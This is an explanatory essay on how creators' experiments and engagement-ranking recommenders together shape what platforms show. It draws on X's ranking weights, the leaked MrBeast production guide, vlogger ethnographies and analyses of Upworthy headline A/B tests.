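# How content creators and ranking algorithms together find what captures attention

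## Two searches over one audience

Creators and recommenders together determine what people see on the large platforms for video, news and short posts. A creator is anyone who makes content for a platform and gains from its reach, from a lone video maker to a newspaper's social media desk. A recommender is the software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Both respond to engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and shares. If a certain kind of title brings in clicks, creators write more titles like it, and the recommender shows those titles more often.

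Sometimes the outcome is content that viewers watch and afterwards wish they had not. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the usual positions on the cause: either people on Twitter are too negative, or Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity; either YouTube's algorithm pushes users into rabbit holes, or users go there of their own accord. He thinks such patterns arise from people and software acting on each other, and that researchers are not close to observing the feedback loops in full. He may well be right, but this leaves open how much each side contributes, and answering that requires knowing what each side does.

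### How a recommender works

A platform's content supply, all the items available to the recommender, is far too large to score afresh each time someone opens the app, so the recommender first gathers a smaller set of candidates. X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case because it has published large parts of its code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version, in which each request gathered roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version and found about 1,700.

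In the second step, a model estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or otherwise react to each candidate. X's 2025 code covers 15 such reactions. The estimates are based mainly on past behaviour, in effect on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves behavioural data on more than half a million videos, according to a calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

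Then comes ranking. The recommender needs a single number to sort by, and the quantity it uses is the ranking rule. At X the rule is a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives it. In 2023 a reply had weight 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. As Li and Gao point out, the probabilities are forecasts, whereas the weights are a judgement by the platform about what each reaction is worth. The judgement matters a good deal. Take a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another with a 30% chance of a like and no chance of a reply (both made up for illustration). Under the 2023 weights the first scores 0.185 and the second 0.15. In August 2026 X published weights that put a reply at 5.0. If the like weight stays at 0.5, the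 first post drops to 0.10 and the order flips, though no user has changed in any way.

Other platforms use the same method but predict different quantities. YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes how LinkedIn predicts two main kinds of action, a long pause on a post and a "contribution" (a like, comment or share), and combines the weighted scores. LinkedIn then applies filters and adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed.

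In the last step, users' responses to what they see become training data for the next version of the model. LinkedIn trains on post impressions, each labelled with what the member did, and keeps a random tenth of those that drew no click. A recommender therefore learns directly only about items that somebody made and that an earlier version of it displayed. Platforms reduce this limitation by testing unfamiliar material on users, and TikTok does this more than most.

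The recommender is poor at predicting what an individual will do. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts the chance that a user engages with a given recommendation below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The recommender is much better at finding items that will hold many people's attention. Engineers put little psychology into it, but it can still exploit a human weakness that none of them thought of, because the weakness leaves a pattern in the data.

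### The creators' loop

Creators run their own loop, in which they vary something, publish it, read the statistics, keep what worked, and copy rivals who did better. Much of what they vary is the packaging or the hook. Packaging is what a viewer sees before choosing an item, chiefly the title and thumbnail. The hook is the opening seconds or words, meant to stop the viewer from leaving. Creators vary topics, lengths and formats more slowly because these are harder to change.

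YouTube has built part of this loop into its software. According to its help page *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, creators can upload up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations for one video. The tool then runs an A/B test, showing the versions to different groups of viewers at the same time and comparing the results. Within two weeks, the version with the largest share of watch time is shown to everyone; if no version clearly wins, the first one uploaded stays. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Title A/B Testing Rolls Out Globally To Creators* reports that title tests are now available worldwide to every creator with access to the platform's advanced features. YouTube chose watch time over clicks on the grounds that a good title should keep people from clicking on the wrong video. That is reasonable, but it means the creator's test and the platform's ranking rule measure nearly the same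 thing, and neither measures whether viewers were glad they watched.

Most of the loop is cruder. YouTube offers no such test for Shorts, its short vertical videos, so a creator who wants to compare two openings has to post two videos. Creators also can't see the ranking rule, only its effect on their numbers. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) models a creator as picking a direction at random, checking whether a small change that way would do better, and making the change if so and staying put if not. A creator who works this way can get stuck on a mediocre format, because every small change looks worse even if a very different format would do much better. Copying a rival is a way out, because it lets the creator jump to a distant format that has already worked for someone else.

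The statistics are also noisy. On TikTok, the top fifth of an account's videos get 76% of its views, and the most popular video has on average 64 times the views of the median one, according to figures in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A creator can learn little from a single hit about why it succeeded, but creators seem to act on hits anyway. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gurjar and colleagues that users who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their posts more like the ones that had brought the attention. Another common response is to post a lot in the hope that some posts will become hits.

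### A search that nobody runs

Creators collectively carry out a distributed search. Many of them try things in parallel, so together they test far more variants than any studio could. Reach acts as selection, because most variants draw few viewers and creators have little reason to repeat them. Imitation acts as inheritance, because creators copy successful formats from one another, and a format can spread this way without anyone understanding why it works.

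This process resembles natural selection, a comparison scholars of culture have long used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* says that theorists such as Mesoudi find the Darwinian properties of variation, heritability and selection in culture, but cautions that the analogy does not settle the philosophical questions. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) recounts an argument by Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) that intelligent machines now alter variation, transmission and selection at the same time, and that recommenders change whom and what people learn from.

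For feeds, the comparison fails in at least two ways. Genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism, whereas creators study the ranking rule and choose variations they expect to do well. Creators also sometimes refuse a format that would win because they are ashamed of it or fear for their reputation. They can therefore find a weak spot much faster than blind variation would, but they can also choose not to exploit it.

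The other difference is that a recommender retrains on the items that succeed, whereas a cold winter that selects for thick fur doesn't change in response to the animals that survive it. A recommender also selects on a forecast, giving a new item its first audience because similar items did well. A creator who imitates last month's success is therefore giving the model an item similar to those it already rates highly. The platform's engineers can also change the weights. Economists look for an equilibrium, a state in which no creator can gain by changing only their own content, but such a state may not last when the ranking rule keeps changing.

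A recommender can only choose among existing items, so it cannot show a viewer the video that would keep her up until three in the morning if nobody has made it. Creators can make that video, but they cannot put it in front of her on their own, and they have less reason to make it if they have no prospect of reaching her.

### Weakness and ordinary preference

An audience weakness is a tendency to engage with something that one would not, on reflection, choose to be shown. In an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a TikTok user swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor does not look like one, and dwells on an angry video that she enjoys in the moment and regrets later. Plenty of lowbrow viewing does not fit this definition, such as an hour of pratfalls every Friday that the viewer, if asked on Saturday, would choose to watch again.

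The counterpart on the content side is bait, a feature that raises engagement while making the viewer worse off. A striking thumbnail that raises engagement is therefore bait only if it also makes the viewer worse off. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) make the same distinction in *Clickbait vs. Quality*. In their model, quality raises both engagement and the viewer's utility, while "gaming tricks" raise engagement and lower utility. One item can have plenty of both, so an item that contains bait may still have value, as when a careful documentary has a misleading title.

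The hard part is "on reflection". Some yardstick has to stand in for it, and the obvious ones all have trouble.

Later regret is the most direct measure, and platforms can get it by asking viewers afterwards whether they are sorry they watched. The answer depends on when they ask. A person may feel bad two hours after opening an app, or may feel fine for half a year and then conclude that it never did them any good. Platforms can test for the first kind of regret within days but can hardly measure the second, because an app changes many times in six months and they rarely run a test that long. Timing can even reverse a result. Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. People also regret whole evenings without regretting any one video, which makes it hard to tell which videos caused the regret.

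A stated preference is what people say they want to see when asked. Their answers don't commit them to anything, so some people name what they wish they wanted. Others don't know what they want. A man who tells a survey that he wants less celebrity gossip may be content with the amount he gets.

Willingness to pay gives respondents a stake in their answers, because they give up money to keep or avoid something. But the sums depend on income, and a single video is worth too little to price, so the method works better for whole platforms than for particular features. A more serious problem here is that a strong habit raises what people will pay to keep feeding it, which inflates the measure that is supposed to detect this weakness. An app that people keep only because their friends are on it will also look more valuable than they think it is.

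These yardsticks need not agree, and any figure for the share of bait in a feed is a figure under one of them.

### Three hypotheses

Under the algorithm hypothesis, the ranking rule causes most of the damage. Bait was always in the content supply, and ranking by engagement makes it more visible. If that is right, giving a user a different ranking of the same supply should immediately remove most of the bait from their feed. The supply should also look much the same on platforms with very different ranking rules.

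According to the creator hypothesis, people who earn their living from attention will produce bait under any system in which audiences choose what to consume, as tabloids did on newsstands. The hypothesis predicts that changing the ranking algorithm will have little effect on the amount of bait, that bait will thrive even where there is no recommender, as in newsletters, and that creators will produce more of it the more they need reach.

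Coupling is the mutual adjustment in which creators adapt to the ranking rule and the recommender learns from the adapted content. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) describes the creators' side, in which competition to appear in recommendations lets the recommender shape creators' incentives and therefore the mix of available content. The coupling hypothesis predicts that most of the bait appears only when both creators and the recommender are adapting. When a platform changes its rule for everyone, the supply should shift over the following weeks or months towards whatever the new rule rewards, such as more quarrels if replies count or longer videos if minutes count. The same ranking rule should also do more harm with today's content than with content made before creators learned the rule.

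All three can be partly true at once. The disagreement is about sizes, and some arithmetic helps to show what "size" could mean here.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. They give the share of bait in what users see on an imaginary platform.

| | Unadapted content | Adapted content |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ranking | 10% | 15% |
| Engagement ranking | 20% | 50% |

Compared with the top-left cell, switching to engagement ranking without changing the content adds 10 percentage points, and letting creators adapt under neutral ranking adds 5. If these effects simply added up, the bottom-right cell would be 25%, but it is 50%. The interaction between them therefore accounts for 25 points of the 40-point rise. Such an interaction could arise because engagement ranking has little strong bait to promote until creators adapt, while under neutral ranking the strong bait they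 make gets no more exposure than anything else.

Arithmetic alone cannot determine how to divide the 25 points between the algorithm and the creators, because removing either part eliminates all 25. Adding the ranking first credits the algorithm with 10 points of the full 40-point increase and the creators with 30, while adding the creators first credits them with 5 and the algorithm with 35. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, averages over both orders and gives the algorithm 22.5 and the creators 17.5. Dividing the 25 in proportion to the separate effects, two to one, gives totals of about 26.7 and 13.3. Each of these splits is a convention, and even the figure of 25 depends on the convention that effects add. Engagement ranking alone doubles the bait and adaptation alone multiplies it by 1.5, so if effects are instead assumed to multiply, the expected result from both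 is 30% and the excess is 20 points.

An experiment that gives neutral ranking to a few users of the mature platform leaves the creators adapted to everyone else's feed, so it compares 50% with 15% and measures the algorithm's effect as 35 points. If a study could remove the creators' adaptation but keep the ranking, it would compare 50% with 20% and measure the effect of adaptation as 30 points. Both estimates are correct, but they add up to 65 points, more than the total effect of 40, because each includes the full interaction between ranking and adaptation.

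A deeper problem with the table is that its columns depend on its rows. Creators adapt partly because the ranking rewards them for it. If that were their only reason, a platform that had ranked neutrally from its first day would be at 10%, and all 40 points would be due to the ranking rule, including the 5 attributed to creators. If creators would instead have picked up the same tricks anyway, from tabloids or from each other, that platform would be at 15%, and the ranking rule would account for 35 points. The rows also depend on the columns. A recommender never exposed to adapted content would have learned somewhat different patterns, so the 20% cell describes software that no longer exists.

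"Neutral" needs care too. Newest-first order is also a ranking rule, and it rewards whoever posts most often. Creators would adapt to that.

### What each kind of evidence holds fixed

No study fills in all four cells for a real platform. Each design varies one part of the system and holds another fixed, which determines what it can show about the algorithm, the creators or their coupling. For example, Chan and colleagues showed 585 participants identical sets of Reddit posts in different orders, and found that moving a post from the top to places six to ten cut its odds of engagement by about 40%. Because the posts were the same, the difference is due to position, but the experiment doesn't show what people would post if position worked differently. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the feed algorithm on for some users of a live platform and off for others, which also left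 the supply of content unchanged.

| Kind of evidence | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Creators' own accounts | Nothing by design | Nothing |
| Randomised tests of headlines and thumbnails | Packaging | The item underneath, the ranking rule, rival creators |
| Experiments on users' feeds | Ranking, for some users | The content supply |
| Experiments on creators' rewards | What some creators receive | The ranking rule and most other creators |
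| Formal models | Whatever the modeller varies | Everything else, by assumption |
| Platform rule changes | The ranking rule, for everyone | Nothing; creators, users and events all move |
| Natural experiments on production | Incentives, for some creators | Conditions that affected and unaffected creators share |
| Timing of production and viewing | Nothing by design | Nothing; order in time stands in for control |

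## What creators say they do

Creators' accounts show what they intend and believe, which experiments on users' feeds do not measure. However, these accounts cannot separate the effect of the ranking rule from the effect of people adapting to it. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and fieldwork, and some comes from an internal training manual that leaked in 2024.

Some Instagram creators pin abusive comments to the top of the comments section, where followers shame the people who wrote them. Users call this the "pin of shame". In *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed 20 creators who had pinned negative comments. One fitness creator with 29,000 followers pinned a racist remark under a video that had reached 140,000 views, and more than 100 replies attacked the commenter. The creators wanted to punish offenders, teach their audience what was acceptable and get support.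 Some also hoped the quarrel would increase engagement and so help the video reach more people, a theory of the algorithm that Shim and Jhaver call potentially incorrect. The theory would have been a sensible guess under X's 2023 weights, but those weights aren't evidence of how Instagram ranks videos.

*Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) hypothesizes that creators think replying to hateful comments, or leaving them up, brings more reach than deleting them. If many creators think so, they have a reason to leave abuse up even if no ranking rule rewards it.

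### The MrBeast production guide

Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, runs the most-subscribed channel on YouTube, which had more than 317 million subscribers in 2024. *Youtube’s MrBeast looks for ‘obsessed’ employees* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported on his company's 36-page manual for new staff, which Rosanna Pansino, a YouTuber and a critic of his, had posted that August. According to Passionfruit's *‘How to Succeed at MrBeast Production’ Handbook Leaked*, a former employee sent her the manual and she checked it with four others. Two former producers separately told Passionfruit it was genuine, while a spokesperson for MrBeast declined to comment on whether it was. The manual has no date but seems to come from 2022.

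In *How To Succeed In MrBeast Production*, MrBeast names three measures that matter. Click-through rate is the share of people who click after seeing the thumbnail. Average view duration is how long viewers watch on average, and average percentage viewed is the average percentage of the video they watch. He tells staff to worry less about average percentage viewed, because he or a colleague usually sets the video's length and the staff's job is to keep people watching for as long as possible.

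The company decides whether to film a video based on click-through rate. Spending 50 hours in ketchup takes about as much effort as spending them in a front yard, but he reckons the ketchup video is easily a hundred times more viral. He thinks changing "I Spent" to "I Survived" in the title would help further, and that more extreme is generally better.

The title and thumbnail then determine how the video is made. In one of MrBeast's examples, a thumbnail shows the world's largest bouncy castle, which is yellow and surrounded by tall buildings. If the video opens on an ordinary red castle in a field, viewers feel cheated and leave, so the crew has to know the thumbnail before it can choose a castle or a location. Average view duration therefore penalises bait that makes a false promise, but it doesn't discourage titles that are extreme and true.

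The guide's most exacting advice is about the opening. For one video, MrBeast reports that 60 million people clicked and 21 million of them, or 35%, left within the first minute, which he considers good compared with other channels. He guesses that poor lighting, an unplanned introduction or a mismatch with the thumbnail would have left him with about 20 million viewers at that point instead of 39 million. From the first minute to the third, the video has to start showing what it promised. A film about a man surviving in the woods should cover several days in that time, so that viewers want to know how much longer he will last. A "re-engagement", a spectacle meant to hold people who are getting bored, comes around the third minute, and there is usually another around the sixth.

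He writes that after six minutes, viewers are probably in a "lull", in which they watch "without even realizing they are watching a video". He says weaker material and long explanations can go there. He advises against signaling that the end is near, except to build anticipation for the payoff, and recommends ending abruptly.

As evidence that this works, MrBeast compares two videos of almost the same length. One had 120 million views and the other 45 million, and people watched the more popular one for 1 minute 38 seconds longer on average. He takes this as proof that viewers liked it more and that YouTube's system detected it. The comparison can't establish that, because whatever kept people watching the more popular video may also have made more people click on it.

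MrBeast does not always follow the numbers. His crew used a crane to lower a house into a circle for a video in which a man could win $500,000 by living there for 100 days. MrBeast admits there were far easier ways to hold viewers, but he wanted to do something no other channel could. He also stopped giving money to streamers on Twitch, a live-video site, after about a dozen videos, although fans begged for more, because he believes every format wears out. A creator who only made small changes and kept those that improved the numbers would not have made either choice.

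### How a discovery spreads

Anyone can copy a successful video, but they can't tell from the video alone which parts mattered or what its maker tried and dropped, so creators talk to each other. MrBeast calls other YouTubers several times a week to ask what they are testing. He urges his staff to use consultants for everything, and claims he could take a beginner from 100 subscribers to 10,000 in a month.

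Smaller creators have simpler versions of the same thing. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) spent three years among British beauty vloggers, who post video diaries and make-up videos. She followed more than 30 channels with at least 10,000 subscribers each, and interviewed ten vloggers and nine people who worked around them, such as talent agents. She uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories about recommenders that creators develop and share with each other. A lifestyle vlogger she calls Astrid described asking friends whether they were having a terrible week too. The friends serve as a crude control group, because if everyone's views have fallen, the platform has probably changed something, whereas if only Astrid's have, the problem may be her videos.

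Access to this talk is uneven. One of the vloggers Bishop interviewed belonged to a Facebook group for full-time YouTubers, and even a group for small channels in London required proof that applicants lived locally and posted regularly. The Internet Creators Guild circulated a log of apparent platform changes that members had noticed. Membership cost $75 to $500 a year, and one interviewee had not joined because she was a student with no money. Others asked their fans for help. When the American vlogger Rachel Levin asked followers for pictures of their subscription pages, to see whether her video was appearing there, she got 41 images, many irrelevant.

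The talk affected what people made. One successful vlogger told Bishop that she started with beauty videos because she had heard they did well on YouTube, and that many other women she knew had done the same.

Paid advice reaches more people at once. In *Algorithmic experts*, Bishop (2020) studied two Americans who sold it: Matthew Patrick, whose channel had about 11 million subscribers, and Matthew Gielen, a consultant. She analysed their videos, articles and talks from 2015 to 2018, attended workshops and interviewed Gielen. Some of what such experts teach has a solid source, such as a freely available paper on recommendations that YouTube's engineers published in 2016. Much of the rest mixes channel statistics with opinion. Gielen advised creators to keep to one topic and, citing a chart of views against length, to make videos of 10 to 13 minutes. In Bishop's view, such advice teaches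 creators to fit what YouTube and its advertisers already want.

MacDonald (2023), in *How It Actually Works*, judged the knowledge in videos about YouTube's algorithm to be largely speculative, but argued that the videos still benefit the platform because they teach creators how to value and format their content. Urban (2026), in *Learning the algorithm*, computationally analyzed 179 such videos and found a recurring message that creators can win visibility if they watch their metrics, keep adjusting and discipline themselves.

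When thousands of creators hear the same lesson in the same month, the content supply can change much faster than it would through private experiments. Videos may also become more alike, though people in the business disagree about how much. Digiday's *The creator economy’s stance on AI is shifting — again* discusses a new YouTube tool for comparing whole versions of a video. One marketing executive in the article feared that every video would start to look similar. Another wasn't worried, because hooks go out of date so quickly.

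### Whether they know what they are exploiting

Creators mostly know that a version worked, but not why. MrBeast says that he and his friends would study one minor detail for 20 hours straight, and that they found fewer viewers left when a video opened with better lighting. He doesn't explain why, and he can use the finding without an explanation.

Experts tend to explain why a tactic works. In a talk that Bishop describes, Gielen recommended yellow thumbnails because yellow triggers the red and green cones in the eye. Patrick drew on the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget and the Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky to explain why clickbait works. Bishop regards this as cherry-picking from science, and that seems right, since the fact about cones applies to every yellow object and can't predict which thumbnail will do best.

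Sometimes creators clearly know what they are appealing to. In 2011 and 2012, a group of women on YouTube, nicknamed the Reply Girls, used pictures of their cleavage as thumbnails and drew millions of views.

The "lull" is harder to judge. MrBeast goes beyond noticing that a version worked, because he describes a state of mind in the viewer and places weaker material to take advantage of it. But absorption is not in itself a weakness in the audience, since a reader deep in a good novel also forgets that she is reading and may be glad of it afterwards. MrBeast also treats viewing time elsewhere as proof of enjoyment, though someone who keeps watching without noticing adds to that time without deciding to continue. He may sincerely want to please his viewers, as he insists he does, and still not find out whether he has.

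### Algorithm, audience or income

Creators often blame "the algorithm" when asked what drives them. *Precarity, discrimination and (in)visibility*, an ethnography of YouTube creators, found that they variously see it as an all-powerful god or a black box to be opened, and that it puts pressure on them as they struggle for visibility and income. The pressures to be seen and to earn are hard to separate when income depends on views and views depend on recommendations. In a newspaper interview that Bishop quotes, the British vlogger Emma Blackery described people who left their jobs for YouTube and could no longer support themselves once the algorithm changed.

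Astrid mostly makes videos about books, but she occasionally makes a beauty or lifestyle video, such as a tour of her room or a look inside her bag, because these get about five times as many views as anything else she makes. When Bishop asked whether the extra views came from searches, Astrid answered that the videos blended into the beauty community. Perhaps more people want such videos, or perhaps the recommender can place them more easily. Her statistics would look the same either way, so her story fits both the creator hypothesis and the algorithm hypothesis.

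Kelley Cotter analysed online discussions among Instagram influencers, who treated the pursuit of reach as a "visibility game" with rules to work out. Bishop recounts that some of them faked interaction by using bots and following accounts strategically, because they believed that interaction would raise their visibility. Viewers don't enjoy comments from bots, so an influencer who pays for them must be trying to influence the ranking algorithm or people who judge her by her numbers.

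YouTube officially advises creators that the algorithm will promote whatever the audience likes. MrBeast more or less agrees. He writes that the goal of his content is to excite him, and that he is excited by whatever he thinks will make viewers happy. He has the biggest channel on the platform, so he has little reason to see a conflict between pleasing viewers and being promoted. In her 2019 interviews, Bishop found that good experiences of the algorithm were more common among the most privileged vloggers, often white and middle-class.

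Professional habits can change how strongly people respond to the same kind of metric. In *Metrics at Work* (2020), the sociologist Angèle Christin used fieldwork and interviews to compare an American and a French news website, both of which tracked their traffic in real time. In New York, editors followed the figures closely, while most staff writers paid them little attention. In Paris, journalists spoke of clicks with contempt but worried about them anyway, because they took traffic as a sign of their standing with the public.

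Creators who don't depend on advertising income also feel pressure to be visible. For *Influencer Creep* (2025), Bishop interviewed artists who market their work online but mostly sell art rather than advertising. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Artist Is Present (Online)*, she argues that pursuing visibility is changing the art itself.

### Creators who hold back

Educational YouTubers are perhaps the clearest example of partial resistance. *Playing “Google’s Game”* (Eschebach, Banovic and McDonald, 2025) examines how they earn a living, which most did by combining advertising with sponsorship and direct support from viewers. They make videos because they care about their subjects. But they compete with video-game footage and other fast, clickbait-heavy material, as McDonald explains in Boston University's *Educational YouTubers Balance Integrity and Income in the Age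 of Algorithms*. Many found it hard to stay truthful and still get Google's algorithm to put them at the top of the page.

Direct support from viewers may matter a good deal here. Advertising pays for reach, including clicks that people soon regret, whereas monthly donations come from people who have thought about it and decided the videos are worth money. A few thousand donors could sustain a slow lecture channel that would never compete well for clicks. It is unclear how often this happens, because there is little evidence on creators who profit from slower, calmer formats.

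Other refusals are partly about identity. Castellví Lloveras and Oliva interviewed 18 Spanish creators who post about culture, art or politics, and found that they tried to distance themselves from social media celebrities and wanted recognition as legitimate cultural workers. But how people describe themselves is weak evidence of how they choose a thumbnail. Astrid, who covers books most weeks and makes a beauty video when she wants a boost, may be more typical than creators who refuse outright. She added that she enjoyed making the beauty videos.

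A creator who holds back from making bait gives up reach. This has little effect on what viewers see if others are willing to make the same bait, because the recommender still has plenty to show.

### False beliefs and missing voices

Creators' theories of the algorithm are often wrong or impossible to check. *Algorithmic Anthropomorphizing, Platform Gossip, and Backlashes* (2025) examined 144 posts by beginners on the Reddit forum r/NewTubers. Many described the algorithm as if it were a person with intentions, others tried to demystify it, and some posts drew a backlash from the community. More experienced creators have theories too. A popular vlogger assured a colleague on Twitter that the algorithm rewards 15 minutes of uploads a week, citing "something" in YouTube's playbook. Another told Bishop she suspected YouTube had put her on a list of favoured channels, although she had heard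 that the relevant page was fully automatic.

Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger whom Bishop discusses, argued that YouTube's recommendations lead from one white creator to the next. She couldn't prove this from her own channel, but that doesn't make it false, and neither does YouTube's assurance that good videos find their audience.

Experts don't have much better evidence. Patrick wanted to ask his audience to unsubscribe and resubscribe to test whether newer subscribers bring more views, but he admitted on a podcast that he had never dared to. As Bishop points out, experts only have data from the few channels they can access, and Gielen's came from a niche animation channel.

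Mistaken beliefs can last because they do creators little harm and the statistics are too noisy to disprove them. A vlogger who uploads 15 minutes a week because she thinks the algorithm favors it will take a good month as confirmation. Such beliefs also change what creators make. If creators wrongly think that quarrels bring reach, they will start more of them, and the recommender will then be trained on how people react. Because creators adapt to what they think the ranking rule is, their output may change late or in the wrong direction when the actual rule changes.

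The samples skew towards successful creators. MrBeast wrote his guide after he had succeeded, and there is no record of how many channels front-loaded their first minute just as carefully and failed. Bishop chose vloggers who earned, or had recently earned, much of their living from YouTube, and only one of the ten had given up. Shim and Jhaver spoke only to people who had already pinned a hostile comment, so their interviews can't show how common the practice is.

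What creators say also depends on whom they are talking to. When the vlogger Tanya Burr complained on Twitter that the algorithm had messed up a video she had worked hard on, she may well have meant it, but as Bishop notes, the complaint also reminded her fans to look for her videos. Experts have advice to sell. The MrBeast guide is better evidence because its readers had to work from it, though it is partly a pep talk. Creators can blame the algorithm for a lurid thumbnail or say that the audience wanted it. Both explanations flatter them, and they haven't seen how the same video would have done under a different ranking rule.

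## Randomised tests of headlines and thumbnails

When a video does well, its maker can't tell how much the title contributed, but a randomised A/B test can measure this. The story or video stays the same while people are randomly shown different headlines or thumbnails, so any reliable difference in clicks comes from that change. These tests measure how much a creator can gain by trying different versions while the ranking rule and competing items stay the same. They measure that gain in clicks or minutes, and don't show whether anyone regretted clicking.

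### How Upworthy tested

The main public record of such tests comes from Upworthy, an American site launched in 2012 to find large audiences for "stuff that matters". *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains every test the site ran from 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015. The 32,487 tests compared 150,817 packages, each a headline usually combined with an image. They produced about 538 million impressions (visits to which the software assigned a package) and 8.2 million clicks.

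Upworthy's writers looked for material online that they thought could be far more popular with better promotion. The site commonly required 25 headlines for a story, and editors tested only the most promising, comparing about five packages per test on average. The tested package appeared among the other links on a page, sometimes at the bottom, where many visitors never saw it. Those visits still counted as impressions, so the recorded click rates understate how often people who read a headline clicked on it.

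Editors watched the results on a dashboard and stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough. The dashboard showed a "significance" score, which had little to do with statistical significance and compared a package with earlier ones using a formula that the engineers kept changing. Editors then published one version across the site, though not always the one with the most clicks. If they liked none of the results, they wrote new headlines and tested again.

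Upworthy chose between headlines without a recommender, which shows that a publisher can run this kind of search alone. But many of its readers came from social media links, and Matias and colleagues report that staff believed the mix of readers changed from day to day. If a story about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's fans could briefly make up most of the test audience.

Two outside researchers, Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson, raised concerns that the groups in some of the archive's tests were very unequal in size, which random assignment should rarely produce. Matias (2024) traces the fault to the period from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014 and identifies the most likely cause as a cache, a service that stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. The cache probably stored a page with one headline and served it to everyone until the copy expired, then did the same with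 the next headline. If so, one headline might have gone to morning readers and another to afternoon readers, and a difference in clicks could reflect the time of day rather than the headline.

*Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* reports that 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, may have been affected. Matias and colleagues alerted the seven teams that had published causal research based on the archive, and all seven repeated their analyses without those tests. None of the findings changed materially. Matias points out that removing a few thousand tests would be unlikely to overturn a result based on more than 25,000.

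### What a negative word is worth

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to test whether negative headlines attract more readers. They registered their hypotheses before receiving the data, which covered 22,743 tests, about 105,000 packages, 370 million impressions and 5.7 million clicks. Many of the tests varied only the image. Removing these and merging duplicate headlines left 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines, with 205 million impressions and 2.8 million clicks.

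They counted how many words in each headline appear on standard lists of positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so at the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word would lift the rate to about 1.42%, which is 32 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions.

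Words expressing sadness raised clicks, while words expressing joy or fear lowered them. The result for anger was inconclusive. Anger's reputation for spreading content online may come from earlier research, much of which concerned sharing. Robertson told PsyPost, in *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*, that sharing is very public while clicking is private, and that people may have different motives for each. If she is right, a ranking rule that rewards shares will encourage different headlines from one that rewards clicks.

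Upworthy randomly assigned whole headlines, not single words, so an apparent effect of negative words might come from something that tends to accompany them, such as revealing less of the story. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but they could not adjust for everything a good headline writer does. They also caution that a preference for clicking on negative headlines doesn't show how people felt while reading.

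*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) used the same archive to test whether eleven features, including emotion words, pronouns, length and readability, could predict the winner in 24,333 pairs of headlines. The headlines in each pair had the same story and image. A model using these features was right 54.42% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even among pairs with large differences in clicks, its best accuracy was 58.3%.

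Like Robertson, they found that negative words help, but they found no significant effect of positive words. Robertson's estimate for positive words roughly doubles when the model lets the effect vary between stories. The negative effect is therefore small but fairly stable, while the estimate for positive words depends on the method. Some of the uncertainty probably comes from the word lists, which count "pretty" as positive even in "pretty awful" and "like" as positive in almost any sentence. *The Language That Drives Engagement*, another analysis of Upworthy's tests, had people check whether such word counts measured what they were supposed to.

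Time had the largest coefficient in Robertson's analysis. Headlines from one standard deviation later in the site's life had about 27% lower odds of a click, while a standard deviation more negative words raised the odds by only 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best while it was new, which fits MrBeast's belief that every format wears out. However, the comparison over time is between headlines in different tests, so randomisation does not rule out other causes, such as the changes to the site's layout over those years.

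### Why search pays when each effect is small

A gain of 2.3% per negative word is small, but writers who test headlines can vary more than the number of negative words. Headlines for one story can also differ in tone, length, topic, grammar and how much they give away, and a test measures the combined effect without anyone having to explain it. In one Upworthy test, four headlines about a girl and some cartoons all contained negative words, yet their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%. The highest rate was two-thirds above the lowest, though chance accounts for some of that difference.

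Suppose the true appeal of the headlines a writer might think of for a story follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. With a perfect test, the best of 4 headlines would on average be about 1.03*s* above the mean, the best of 10 about 1.54*s* and the best of 100 about 2.51*s*. Each extra headline helps, but by less than the one before. If the average headline has a click rate of 1.4% and *s* is 0.2 percentage points (an assumed figure), the best of 10 would reach about 1.7%, a gain of 22%. That is roughly what nine or ten extra negative words would bring if their effects kept adding up.

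Real tests are noisy. The average Upworthy package had about 3,570 impressions and 54 clicks, which leaves a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points in its click rate. A single test of that size could never detect an effect of 2.3%, and it often picks the wrong winner. If the error has standard deviation *e*, the expected true gain from choosing the apparent best of *n* headlines is

$$G_n = E_n\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

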